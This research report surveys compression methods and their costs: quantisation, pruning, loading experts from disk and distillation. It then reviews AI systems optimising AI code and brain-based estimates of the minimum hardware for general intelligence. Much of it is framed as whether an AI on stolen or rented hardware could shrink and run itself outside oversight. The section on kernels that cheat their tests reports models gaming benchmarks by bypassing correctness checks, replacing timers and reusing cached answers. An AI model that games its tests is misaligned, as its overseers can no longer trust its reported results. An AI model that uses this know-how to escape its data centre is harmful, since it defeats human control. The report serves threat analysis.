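Quantisation shrinks a model's weights in memory by storing each one in fewer bits. It divides the trained weights into small groups, often of 128, and places evenly spaced marks across each group's range. It then rounds each weight to the nearest mark. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* marks. In a group that runs from −0.6 to 0.9, 4 bits give 16 marks spaced 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.27 becomes 0.3. With 2 bits there are four marks, 0.5 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.4.

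Better methods of rounding a model's weights also run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to see which errors matter. GPTQ, one of the most common, rounds the weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory for weights, and the bytes read per token, to about a quarter. It usually doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because the chip converts the weights back to higher precision before multiplying.

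Zhou, Cao and colleagues ran over 800 evaluations for *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) to measure how much ability models lose when quantised. They report the share of the original score that a model keeps, after subtracting what it would get by guessing. The percentages below are for the Qwen3 family, quantised with GPTQ.

| Bits per weight | 0.6B parameters | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
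|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

At 8 bits the loss is too small to measure. At 4 bits it is a few per cent for all but the smallest models, and at 2 bits every model scores close to chance. The 3-bit results depend heavily on the method. The 8-billion-parameter model kept 38% of its score with simple rounding, but 91% with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Larger models also lose less at 3 bits. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the average score fell from 73.7 to 59.2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 79.0 to 77.0 for the 70-billion-parameter version. A general system with a trillion parameters might therefore lose little at 3 or 4 bits, though these tests did not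 directly measure models of that size.

The collapse at 2 bits comes partly from the evenly spaced scale. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) replaced that scale with a codebook, a learned table of typical patterns of several weights. If each pattern covers eight weights, the file stores one 16-bit number for all eight, which identifies one of 65,536 patterns and still takes up 2 bits per weight. They then briefly trained the table entries so that the compressed model's predictions matched the original's. On question-answering tests, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 63.8 in this form and 71.0 at full precision. It therefore kept 90% of its original score, or about 83% after subtracting the 29 points expected from guessing.

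Multiple-choice questions are an easier test, however, than tasks where the model has to write out a solution, such as mathematics and coding. On those tasks, Phi-4-mini kept only 51% of its performance at 2 bits and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 62%, while a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters kept all of it. Its size, rather than its architecture, may have helped, since *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to quantisation than dense models with the same number of parameters. The same paper quantises models of up to 235 billion parameters even further, to three possible values per weight, or 1.58 bits.

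Information theory limits how accurately any code can reproduce a model's weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, the average squared error with *b* bits per weight can't fall below 2^(−2*b*) of their variance, which is 0.4% at 4 bits and 6.25% at 2 bits. Rounding each weight separately gives an error of at least 11.75% at 2 bits, and Sukthanker and colleagues measured 8.0% on real weights for a codebook that encodes eight weights together. Better codes can therefore remove only about another fifth of the codebook's error.

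Further training can get round this limit because it doesn't have to reproduce the old weights. In quantisation-aware training, developers train the model with the rounding in place, so the weights move to values that still work once rounded. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model at 2 bits solved 4.8% of the problems in a mathematics test after GPTQ and 78% after quantisation-aware training.

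The training needs much more hardware than the rounding. Sukthanker and colleagues count about 14 bytes of memory per parameter for full quantisation-aware training, because the machine has to hold the original model, the new weights and the optimiser's running averages. Training only the table entries takes about 2.3 bytes. For Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters, full training would need 14.7 TB, or 184 H100s, and training only the table entries would need 2.5 TB, or 31 H100s. The finished 2-bit file would be about 260 GB and fit on four H100s. A system confined to one server could round its own weights, but it would need access to a small cluster for the training that repairs most of the damage.

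*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) found that quantised models often write more to reach the right answer, which test scores don't measure. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored about the same at 3 bits as at 16 when quantised with GPTQ, but its reasoning was 19% longer on average. With another method, HQQ, its reasoning was 60% longer, and the 4-billion-parameter model's was almost four times as long. These averages come from at most 100 questions per test, so small differences between methods mean little.

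Longer reasoning can cancel the saving from lower precision. On one set of problems, the smaller model took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 at full precision, even though it produced each token faster at 4 bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 cuts the bytes read per token by a quarter. But with the HQQ quantisation method, the 30-billion-parameter model generates so many more tokens at 3 bits that it reads about 16% more weight data per answer. With GPTQ, another quantisation method, it reads about 14% less. The 3-bit file takes up less memory with both methods, which matters more to someone whose machine is too small than to someone paying for tokens.

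### Does more training leave less to squeeze?

A well-trained small model might have less room for compression, because its training has already made fuller use of each weight. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) reported evidence for this from 465 training runs. The more data a model had been trained on, the more its performance fell when it was quantised afterwards, and past some point extra training made the quantised model worse. According to The Decoder, the experiments went up to 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the usual rule for getting the most out of a training budget. The models were small, though, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens.

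If this held at every scale, two of the main ways to reduce the hardware needed to run a model would conflict. Developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter so that they can use them in place of larger ones, but this extra training would make the models harder to quantise without losing quality.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, attribute quantisation error to another part of the training recipe, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. They quantised hundreds of intermediate versions of public models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training. One model, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter. Its quantisation error rose early, barely changed for most of training, then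 jumped when the developers reduced the learning rate, as developers usually do near the end of training.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate came down, the quantisation error was about the same regardless of the amount of data. When they repeated the 2024 experiments with a different learning-rate schedule, the error grew more slowly with more data in their smallest model and stayed level in a larger one. The amount of data therefore seems to matter much less than Kumar et al. concluded. Developers can choose a schedule that makes the finished model easier to compress, or average several versions of the weights, which also reduced the error. Someone who has only the finished weights can't do either without more training.

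### Removing weights

Pruning deletes weights that seem to contribute little. Sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero, while structured pruning removes whole layers or parts of layers. Structured pruning leaves an ordinary, smaller model that needs less memory, bandwidth and arithmetic on any chip.

Sparse pruning does less damage, but it saves less space than the number of deleted weights suggests, because the file has to record where the remaining weights go. If half of the weights in a 4-bit model are zero and the file uses one extra bit per position to mark them, the model needs 3 bits per original weight instead of 4, a saving of a quarter. Sparse pruning also doesn't reduce the arithmetic unless the chip can skip the zeros.

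Retraining does not easily restore the abilities a model loses when many of its layers are removed. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a Llama model that Nvidia cut to half its layers and then retrained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The retrained model kept 49% of the original's score on school mathematics and 34% on a coding test. The public version had not gone through the later training stages that usually improve such skills, so these figures may understate what the method can do.

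Training a small model from scratch may be better than pruning a large one. *Small LLMs* (2026) found that if the new model gets only as many training tokens as the pruned model gets after pruning, the pruned model performs better, though its advantage shrinks as more is cut. If the new model also gets the tokens used to train the original large model, it outperforms a structurally pruned model but not a sparse one. An AI system that already has its own weights has no need to repeat the original training, which favours pruning.

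### Leaving the experts on disk

A model can run without fitting in memory if its owner accepts slower output. *LLM in a flash*, a 2023 paper by Apple researchers, describes a way to do this. The weights stay in flash storage, the kind used in phones and laptops, and the software loads them into memory when they are needed to process a token. The method reduces the delay by loading less data and reading it in larger continuous blocks, which flash storage delivers faster.

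Mixture-of-experts models suit this approach because each token uses few of the experts. In Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese open-weight model, each layer uses 10 of its 512 experts for each token. That is 7.55 billion of the model's 386.55 billion expert parameters, according to *PagedMoE* (2026). The parts that every token uses can stay in memory. *FlashMoE* (2026) puts them at around 5 to 7% of the size of the experts.

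The speed follows from the bandwidth formula, with the disk in place of the chip's memory:

tokens per second ≤ disk bandwidth ÷ bytes per token that are not already in memory

Erdil splits a model's active parameters into those that every token uses and a fraction of the experts. For Large 4, this split gives about 20 billion shared parameters and 1.03 trillion in the selectable experts. At 4 bits per parameter, the shared part takes 10 GB and can stay in memory, while each token needs about 16 GB of experts read from disk. A disk that reads 10 GB a second would allow one token every 1.6 seconds, so ten tokens a second would require sixteen such disks in parallel.

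Suram (2026), in *Cacheable by Design?*, tested the formula on a desktop computer with an 8 GB graphics card, 32 GB of ordinary memory and a disk that reads 2.4 GB a second. The model, Qwen3-235B, takes up 134 GB at 4 bits and uses about 12 GB per token, so the formula's limit is 0.20 tokens a second. The machine managed 0.13 when it started with nothing in memory and 0.44 after running for a while. Suram presents the 0.44 as an exact match with the formula, but that speed would require 5.3 GB a second, more than twice what the disk can deliver. Presumably, over half of the data was already in memory from earlier tokens.

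This reuse is the main way to exceed the speed given by the formula. In a smaller Qwen3 model, Suram found that an expert used for one token had a 44% chance of being used again for the next, about twice the chance under random selection. A cache holding the 13% of experts used most recently served 66% of requests. The same result in the larger model would raise its speed to about 0.9 tokens a second. Reaching ten tokens a second would require caching about 70 GB of experts, four times the fast memory this computer has available for them.

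DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with about 750 billion parameters, is probably the largest model reported to run this way on a small laptop. In *DeepInfer-Mac*, Li (2026) ran it on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory, where it generated 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second. The compressed model takes up 338 GiB on disk, and 7.6 GiB of it stays in memory. The chip can't normally start fetching a layer's experts until the previous layer has finished, because only then is it clear which experts are needed. Li had the software predict the next layer's experts and fetch them early. In a separate test, this raised the speed by 21% and the amount of data read by 5%.

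Long prompts are a worse problem. A single token uses six of the 384 experts in each layer, but the tokens of a long prompt together use most of them, so the computer has to read nearly the whole model from disk. Li's laptop took over five minutes to begin answering a 3,764-token prompt. Long outputs are also impractical. At 0.72 tokens a second, generating the 5 million tokens that GPT-5.2 used on FrontierMath would take 80 days.

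*Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes how Dan Woods ran Qwen3.5-397B on a 48 GB MacBook Pro, using code written largely by Anthropic's Claude. The model first reached 5.5 tokens a second, with its experts stored at 2 bits per weight and four experts used per layer instead of the usual ten. In Claude's own tests, the output was indistinguishable from that of a 4-bit version, but the 2-bit model could not properly call software tools, which an agent has to do constantly. Woods went back to 4 bits, and the speed fell to 4.4 tokens a second.

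Loading weights from disk does not in itself reduce a model's ability, because the chip still does the same calculations. Both laptop projects also quantised the experts, though, and neither tested broadly how much this reduced the model's ability. Someone can therefore run a very large model on a cheap machine, but so slowly that it suits occasional questions much better than long projects.

### Training a smaller replacement

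Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger trained model, the teacher. Given a text, the teacher outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities for the same text closer to the teacher's. The student learns more this way than from the text alone, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been plausible. Students can also learn from answers the teacher has written, without access to its probabilities.

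Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one. The smaller the student, the less memory, bandwidth and arithmetic it needs. Distillation could save more than any other change to an existing model because no formula sets a minimum size for the student in advance. However, the developer has to pay for a training run and find text that covers every ability worth keeping.

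*UniComp* (2026) estimates the cost of making Minitron, a family of 4-billion-parameter models that Nvidia produced by pruning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and distilling the original into what remained. The process used 194 billion tokens, about half of them to adapt the original model to the training text first. On about 256 H100s, this would take 2.3 to 7.5 days. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $28,000 to $92,000. The original model fitted on one gaming card even before it was pruned. The half-depth model that lost most of its coding ability belongs to this family.

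Distilling a large model takes more compute. Suppose Large 4 were distilled into a dense student with 50 billion parameters, about the most that one RTX 5090 can hold at 4 bits. Each training token would take 6 × 50 billion operations for the student and 2 × 52 billion for the teacher, or about 400 billion FLOP. With the 94 billion tokens that Minitron's distillation used, the total would be 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. The teacher would fill one eight-H100 server, and the student, which needs about 12 bytes per parameter during training, would fill most of another. The sixteen chips would need about ten weeks at 40% utilisation, or about nineteen weeks at the Beam run's 21%.

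This calculation is optimistic because Minitron's 94 billion tokens trained a model half the size of its teacher, whereas this student would have a twentieth of Large 4's parameters. If it needed a trillion tokens, the same two servers would take two years. An AI system on stolen or rented hardware could therefore attempt the job, but it would do much better with hundreds of chips than with sixteen.

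Redesign changes a model's architecture, such as the number of experts or the form of the key-value cache, and usually requires training a new model from scratch. The gains can be large. GLM-5.3-Flash outscored the preview of Large 4 with about a third of the memory. Some designs also make a model easier to run from disk. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, stores part of what it has learned in lookup tables that take up 114 GiB of Li's disk, but it needs only a few rows of them for each token.

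New designs can also fail, and developers find out only by training them. Suram tried to train small mixture-of-experts models to choose the same experts for neighbouring tokens, so that a cache would work better. Before starting, he set targets of 30% fewer disk reads and less than 1% loss in prediction quality. The strongest setting cut disk reads by about 60% but reduced quality by 2 to 3%, and no setting met both targets. Another team had reported that the same idea caused almost no loss in quality, in even smaller models and on a single kind of text. Suram's larger model did no better, though he had probably trained it too little for a fair test.

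Combining distillation, quantisation, speculative decoding and loading from disk gives less than the product of their separate gains. Distilled models are small, and quantisation degrades small models most. At 4 bits, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 kept 71% of its score, compared with 98% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Speculative decoding helps least when the main model is already small. Loading from disk combines well with quantisation, because halving the bits per weight halves the data to be read, as long as the quantised model can still perform the task.

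The table gives typical results, with quantisation and pruning in separate rows because their costs differ so much.

| Change | Typical gain | Hardware needed to make the change | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better kernels, scheduling, speculative decoding | 1.2 to 2.5 times the speed; no saving in memory for weights | The chips that will run the model | None beyond rounding |
| Quantisation | A quarter of the 16-bit memory at 4 bits, an eighth at 2 bits | One H100 for models up to 30 billion parameters; up to six with full retraining | About 2 to 5% at 4 bits for models above 4 billion parameters; at 2 bits from 10% to near-total, depending on method and task |
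| Pruning | A quarter to a half of the memory | From one chip to a few hundred, depending on retraining | Over half of mathematics and coding in a model cut to half its layers |
| Experts on disk | About a twentieth of the memory on Li's laptop, at 0.2 to 0.7 tokens a second | The machine that will run the model | None from the loading itself |
| Distillation and redesign | Half the size for Minitron, a third for GLM-5.3-Flash compared with Large 4; no known limit | Hundreds of H100s for days for a small student; a training cluster for a new large model | From none to over half, and hard to know without broad tests |

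## What AI systems have achieved in optimising AI code

Human engineers developed nearly all the methods that cut a model's hardware needs. To shrink itself, an AGI would have to apply these methods, or find better ones, with little human help. Current AI systems already do part of this work. They have written faster kernels, sped up training programs and, in one case, got a very large model to run on a laptop. In most of these projects, though, the AI system worked on code that runs another model. There is much less evidence of AI systems rewriting the code that runs them, and even less of them changing their own weights.

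### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves programs by proposing many changes and keeping the best. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains the procedure. A programmer first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator program. Language models then propose changes, and the evaluator runs and scores every new version. The correct versions with the highest scores go into a database, which supplies examples for the next round of prompts. AlphaEvolve uses two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to find better ones.

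Google used AlphaEvolve to optimise the software that trains Gemini. The system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made that kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster by changing low-level instructions that compilers had already optimised and engineers rarely edit. All these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't check most of them because the code and the machines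 are private.

The *AlphaEvolve* white paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline as autonomous, but people decide what it should optimise and how to measure success. Google DeepMind reports that it set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics worked for many months on their problem descriptions and scoring rules before these reliably led to valid solutions. Kernels are an easier case because a programmer can measure speed directly and compare the new kernel's output with that of the old one.

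Meta has a similar system for its own data centres. In one case study, *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads, where the system merged a matrix multiplication with the normalisation step that follows it. A human expert might have had the same idea, but would have needed a lot of trial and error to find the best tile sizes. The paper estimates that automation cut development time from weeks to hours. These are again Meta's own figures.

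Gains like these are worth a lot of money to a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they hardly affect where a model can run. With a 1% cut in training time, Google could train the same model in the same time on 99,000 chips instead of 100,000.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports much larger speed-ups on a much smaller program. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance but don't help with the method.

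Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold gain as a speed-up for real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. By the utilisation formula, if the new program does the same arithmetic as the old one, the old one must have used less than 2% of the chip's peak speed. On the same assumption, the Beam training run could become at most 4.8 times faster. Claude may also have found ways to do less arithmetic, but engineers will usually have removed most of the waste from code that runs on thousands of chips.

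Comparing the models with each other is more informative, since they all started from the same code. In eleven months, Claude went from somewhat below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it. Mythos Preview is harder to compare with the best human engineers, because Anthropic gives no figure for a person who works on the problem for a week or a month. Anthropic also ran and scored the test itself.

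### A 397-billion-parameter model on a laptop

Dan Woods's March 2026 experiment with Qwen3.5-397B on a 48 GB MacBook is the closest example of an AI system moving a model out of the data centre. Woods gave Apple's paper on reading weights from flash storage to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He then had the agent follow AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" pattern, in which an agent repeatedly edits a program, measures the result and keeps the changes that help. Willison reports that Claude ran 90 experiments. According to WhyOps, the work took roughly eight hours and produced about 7,000 lines of code, none written by a human.

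The model's experts take up 209 GB on disk at 4 bits per weight and 120 GB at 2 bits, while the weights that stay in memory take up 5.5 GB. *Flashchat*, by the GitHub user fiveangle, republishes the project's documentation, which lists the changes the agent tried. These are some of them.

| Change | Effect on speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the program's own cache of experts and rely on the operating system's | 38% faster | Kept |
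| Rearrange the arithmetic that unpacks 4-bit weights | 12% faster | Kept |
| Use Apple's mathematics library for one type of attention layer | That step took 64% less time | Kept |
| Compress the experts on disk | 13% slower | Dropped: unpacking took longer than the shorter reads saved |
| Predict the next experts from those of the previous token | 18% slower | Dropped: only 25% of predictions were right |
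| Choose experts before the usual routing step | 38% slower | Dropped: wrong guesses filled the cache |
| Speculative decoding | No gain | Dropped: each extra token needs its own experts from disk |

Some of these findings would have been hard to predict from theory. Li's laptop project gained 21% by fetching experts early, but Claude found that this brought no benefit on Woods's machine. On its Apple chip, the disk and the graphics processor share a memory controller, and background reads slowed the graphics processor by 73%. Claude learned this by measuring it, which took almost no human time.

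The timings in the documentation also show how much room for improvement remained. At 4 bits, before the agent improved the arithmetic, each of the model's 60 layers took 4.28 milliseconds, of which 2.41 were spent reading experts. That makes 257 milliseconds per token, or 3.9 tokens a second. The improved arithmetic raised the speed to 4.36 tokens a second. If everything except the reading took no time, the speed would be 6.9, so further work on the calculations could not double it. Any larger gain would have to come from a faster disk or from reading less data.

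The project reached its highest speeds by reading less data. It used four experts per layer instead of the model's usual ten. With ten, the reading would take about 6 milliseconds per layer, and the laptop would produce only about 2 tokens a second. Storing the experts at 2 bits raised the speed to 5.74 tokens a second, the figure that drew attention to the project. Unlike a faster kernel, both changes alter the model's output.

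The 2-bit version failed at calling tools because it wrote backslashes instead of quotation marks in JSON, the text format in which agents usually send commands to other software. The 4-bit version fixed this but still uses four experts. Macinchem's *Running Qwen3.5-397B on a M3 MacBook Pro* (2026) quotes the claim that cutting the number of experts to four caused no loss of quality. Willison says the largest drop in quality in Claude's tests came with three experts, but he thought the description of those tests quite thin. The documentation rates the 4-bit version's quality as "excellent" but gives no benchmark scores.

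Critics made stronger objections in *Flash-MoE*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The user Aurornis argued that the result was far from the quality of the full model and that cutting the number of experts was particularly misleading. In their experience, 2-bit models can answer a prompt but get stuck in loops on real work. Another user found that a good 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits usually outperforms one with over 70 billion at 2 bits. These are personal impressions, but they are consistent with the losses in mathematics and coding that Sukthanker and colleagues measured in some 2-bit models.

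Other evidence in the discussion suggests that a carefully made 2-bit version could work better. A user called tarruda had tested a different compressed version of Qwen3.5 that averaged 2.46 bits per weight and kept some parts at higher precision. It scored 82% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with an official 88% for the uncompressed model. In a longer version of the thread on Hacker News, tarruda recalls a coding session of about 70,000 tokens in which the model stayed largely coherent. But this version needs a computer with 128 GB of memory, and nobody else in the thread reports repeating the test.

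Woods's project is good evidence that an AI agent can turn a published method into fast, working code for a particular machine within a day, but weaker evidence that an agent could invent such a method. Most of the memory saving came from Apple's paper and the model's design, and Woods chose the paper, the model and the goal. Others soon extended the work, and within a week Willison (2026) noted reports of Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, running on a laptop with 96 GB of memory.

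### Kernels that cheat their tests

An automated search keeps whichever programs score best, including those that exploit a mistake in the test. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and compared them with the same operations in PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models. Sakana AI reported that the system improved 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and gains of 50 times or more on a few operations. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) reports that the company advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

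Outside users found the problem within days. One of them measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI admitted this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

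The company's researchers later measured how much such flaws can inflate a result. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the most widely used test of kernel writing. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they removed the tasks with known loopholes. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster. On the researchers' own stricter benchmark, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch for inference, with smaller gains for the backward calculations that training also needs.

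Newer models still cheat, and weak comparisons still inflate their results. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on nearly all of KernelBench's 250 problems. Under the usual rules, kernels from GPT-5.5, the best of the seven, appeared to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. The researchers then switched on a PyTorch setting that lets the chip's fast matrix units handle ordinary 32-bit multiplications, which takes one line of code and barely reduces accuracy. They also checked each kernel on inputs that the model had not seen, including negative numbers. After these two corrections, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged only 0.88 times PyTorch's speed.

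One kernel that failed the new checks was for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The original test inputs contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that passed the old check by returning any input of the test's size unchanged. This registered as a 374-fold speed-up.

Despite the average of 0.88, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and an engineer would keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest. AlphaEvolve and Woods's agent made their gains by timing their code and revising it, but the models in this test could not do that and had only five attempts per problem. At 16-bit precision, where PyTorch uses the fast matrix units by default, GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's. However, Zhang and colleagues did not compare the kernels with PyTorch's own compiler,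 which already merges many operations automatically and would have been harder to beat.

The memory results matter more for the minimum hardware. Among GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% raised peak memory use. On the 50 problems that involve whole model architectures, its kernels used about 14% more memory than PyTorch on average. A program can often gain speed by storing more intermediate results, which helps in a data centre but makes a model harder to fit onto a small machine.

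Agents that can run and revise their code have more ways to cheat. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), checks rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. Other submissions replaced the timing function, hid work where the timer did not record it, or saved the correct answer during the accuracy check and reused it during the speed test. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a simpler pattern, in which the model calls an existing library function instead of writing a kernel.

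Cheating is a bigger problem when developers use the test to train a model, because training then rewards the cheat. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identified six kinds of cheating during training. In one, the model wrote a real kernel that only copied the standard library's output, so that the program seemed to contain new work. To catch such cases, the developers used a second language model as a judge and a tool that traces which parts of the code run.

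Stricter tests seem to remove most of the cheating. After both corrections, Zhang and colleagues had 453 kernels that still ran faster than PyTorch. Two language models reviewed these kernels and agreed that six were suspicious, of which four were confirmed as cheating. Those four are under 1% of the total, though the reviewers may have missed others. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) goes further by putting each kernel into a complete program for serving a model, then measuring how long users wait for tokens and whether the model's answers are still accurate. The timer runs as a separate process that the kernel can't reach.

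### Rewriting its own code or weights

Claude wrote the program for Woods's laptop, but the program runs Qwen3.5, and Claude itself ran in a data centre throughout. AlphaEvolve comes closer to self-optimisation, because Google used it to speed up the training of the Gemini models it depends on. The faster kernel benefited later training runs, but the Gemini models that had proposed it kept the same weights and needed the same memory.

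Claude also wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to the company, and at least some of this code helps to train and serve Claude. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use its models, by a factor of a thousand. When an upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. AI systems are already improving the software that trains and runs them, but under human direction and with access to the company's own code. Anthropic does not report how much hardware this work has saved, and whether such savings build on one another is a separate question.

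None of these projects had a model change its own weights. Anthropic writes that AI systems can't yet design and develop their own successors without people. The closest example it describes is an April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but they were training models other than themselves, people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

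Quantisation would be the simplest change to a model's own weights. An agent built on an open-weight model could presumably do it today by downloading a second copy of its weights and rounding them with standard software. Checking the smaller copy would be harder, because a lost ability shows up only in tasks that use it, whereas an evaluator can compare a new kernel's output with the old one's number by number. Claude had judged the 2-bit Qwen3.5 to be as good as the 4-bit one from its own tests, which did not reveal the broken quotation marks.

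## How little hardware general intelligence might need

Kernels, quantisation and distillation all start from an existing model, so their results so far cannot show how small a general system might eventually become. Most attempts to estimate that minimum start from the human brain instead, because it is the only known system that can do everything an AGI would have to do. A program that used computation and memory as efficiently as the brain would need no more of either than the brain has.

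Opinions on how much hardware general intelligence needs differ by many orders of magnitude. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on an Intel 286, a processor from 1982. Byrnes objects that a 286 can address only 16 MB of memory, which is probably too little for what a person has to know. The median estimate from 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus was much higher. They estimated that, five years after the first AI on a par with humans appears, such an AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the peak speed of 300 H100s.

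### One gaming computer

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, estimates the hardware needed to run an AGI that could do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming people have had about three years to make the method efficient. He gives 75% odds that a gaming computer with Nvidia's RTX 4090, the top consumer card of early 2023, could run it at human speed. He gives 85% odds that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

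He estimates the computation from the brain's synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to each other. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and each carries on average 0.1 to 1 signals (spikes) a second. At one FLOP per spike, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

Byrnes considers even 10¹⁴ a generous upper limit, because a program would not have to imitate the brain cell by cell. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but would take orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. In a December 2025 update, he adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 MHz. A program that tried to reproduce the console perfectly struggled on a 3 GHz computer, but less exact programs ran the same games well enough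 at 25 MHz in the 1990s. He guesses that skipping the cell-by-cell imitation would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100, and admits he gives no justification for the number.

Byrnes bases his memory estimate on a comparison with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guesses that engineers could compress GPT-3 to 100 GB, and that it holds 100 times as much as any one person knows about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and the like. One person's knowledge of these things would then take up about 1 GB. Roughly a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate the same amount, which Byrnes thinks is, if anything, too much. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 GB a second, so it could read all 10 GB a hundred times a second.

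In a June 2024 correction, Byrnes raised his memory limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain holds with the capacity it needs. A learning system may need a lot of extra capacity to keep track of ideas that are probably wrong, in case evidence for one of them builds up. He thinks this extra capacity matters less than 1% of the time, and that a compact summary would be enough for the rest.

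He left his odds unchanged, but 100 GB does not fit on the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, or on its successor, the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. His best defence is an earlier remark that most of what people know is dormant at any given moment, which is why a friend sometimes has to remind them of it. A program could likewise leave its dormant knowledge on a disk, as the laptop projects did with their experts. It would then run on one card, at a speed that depended on how often it had to read from the disk.

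### A wider range from the same synapses

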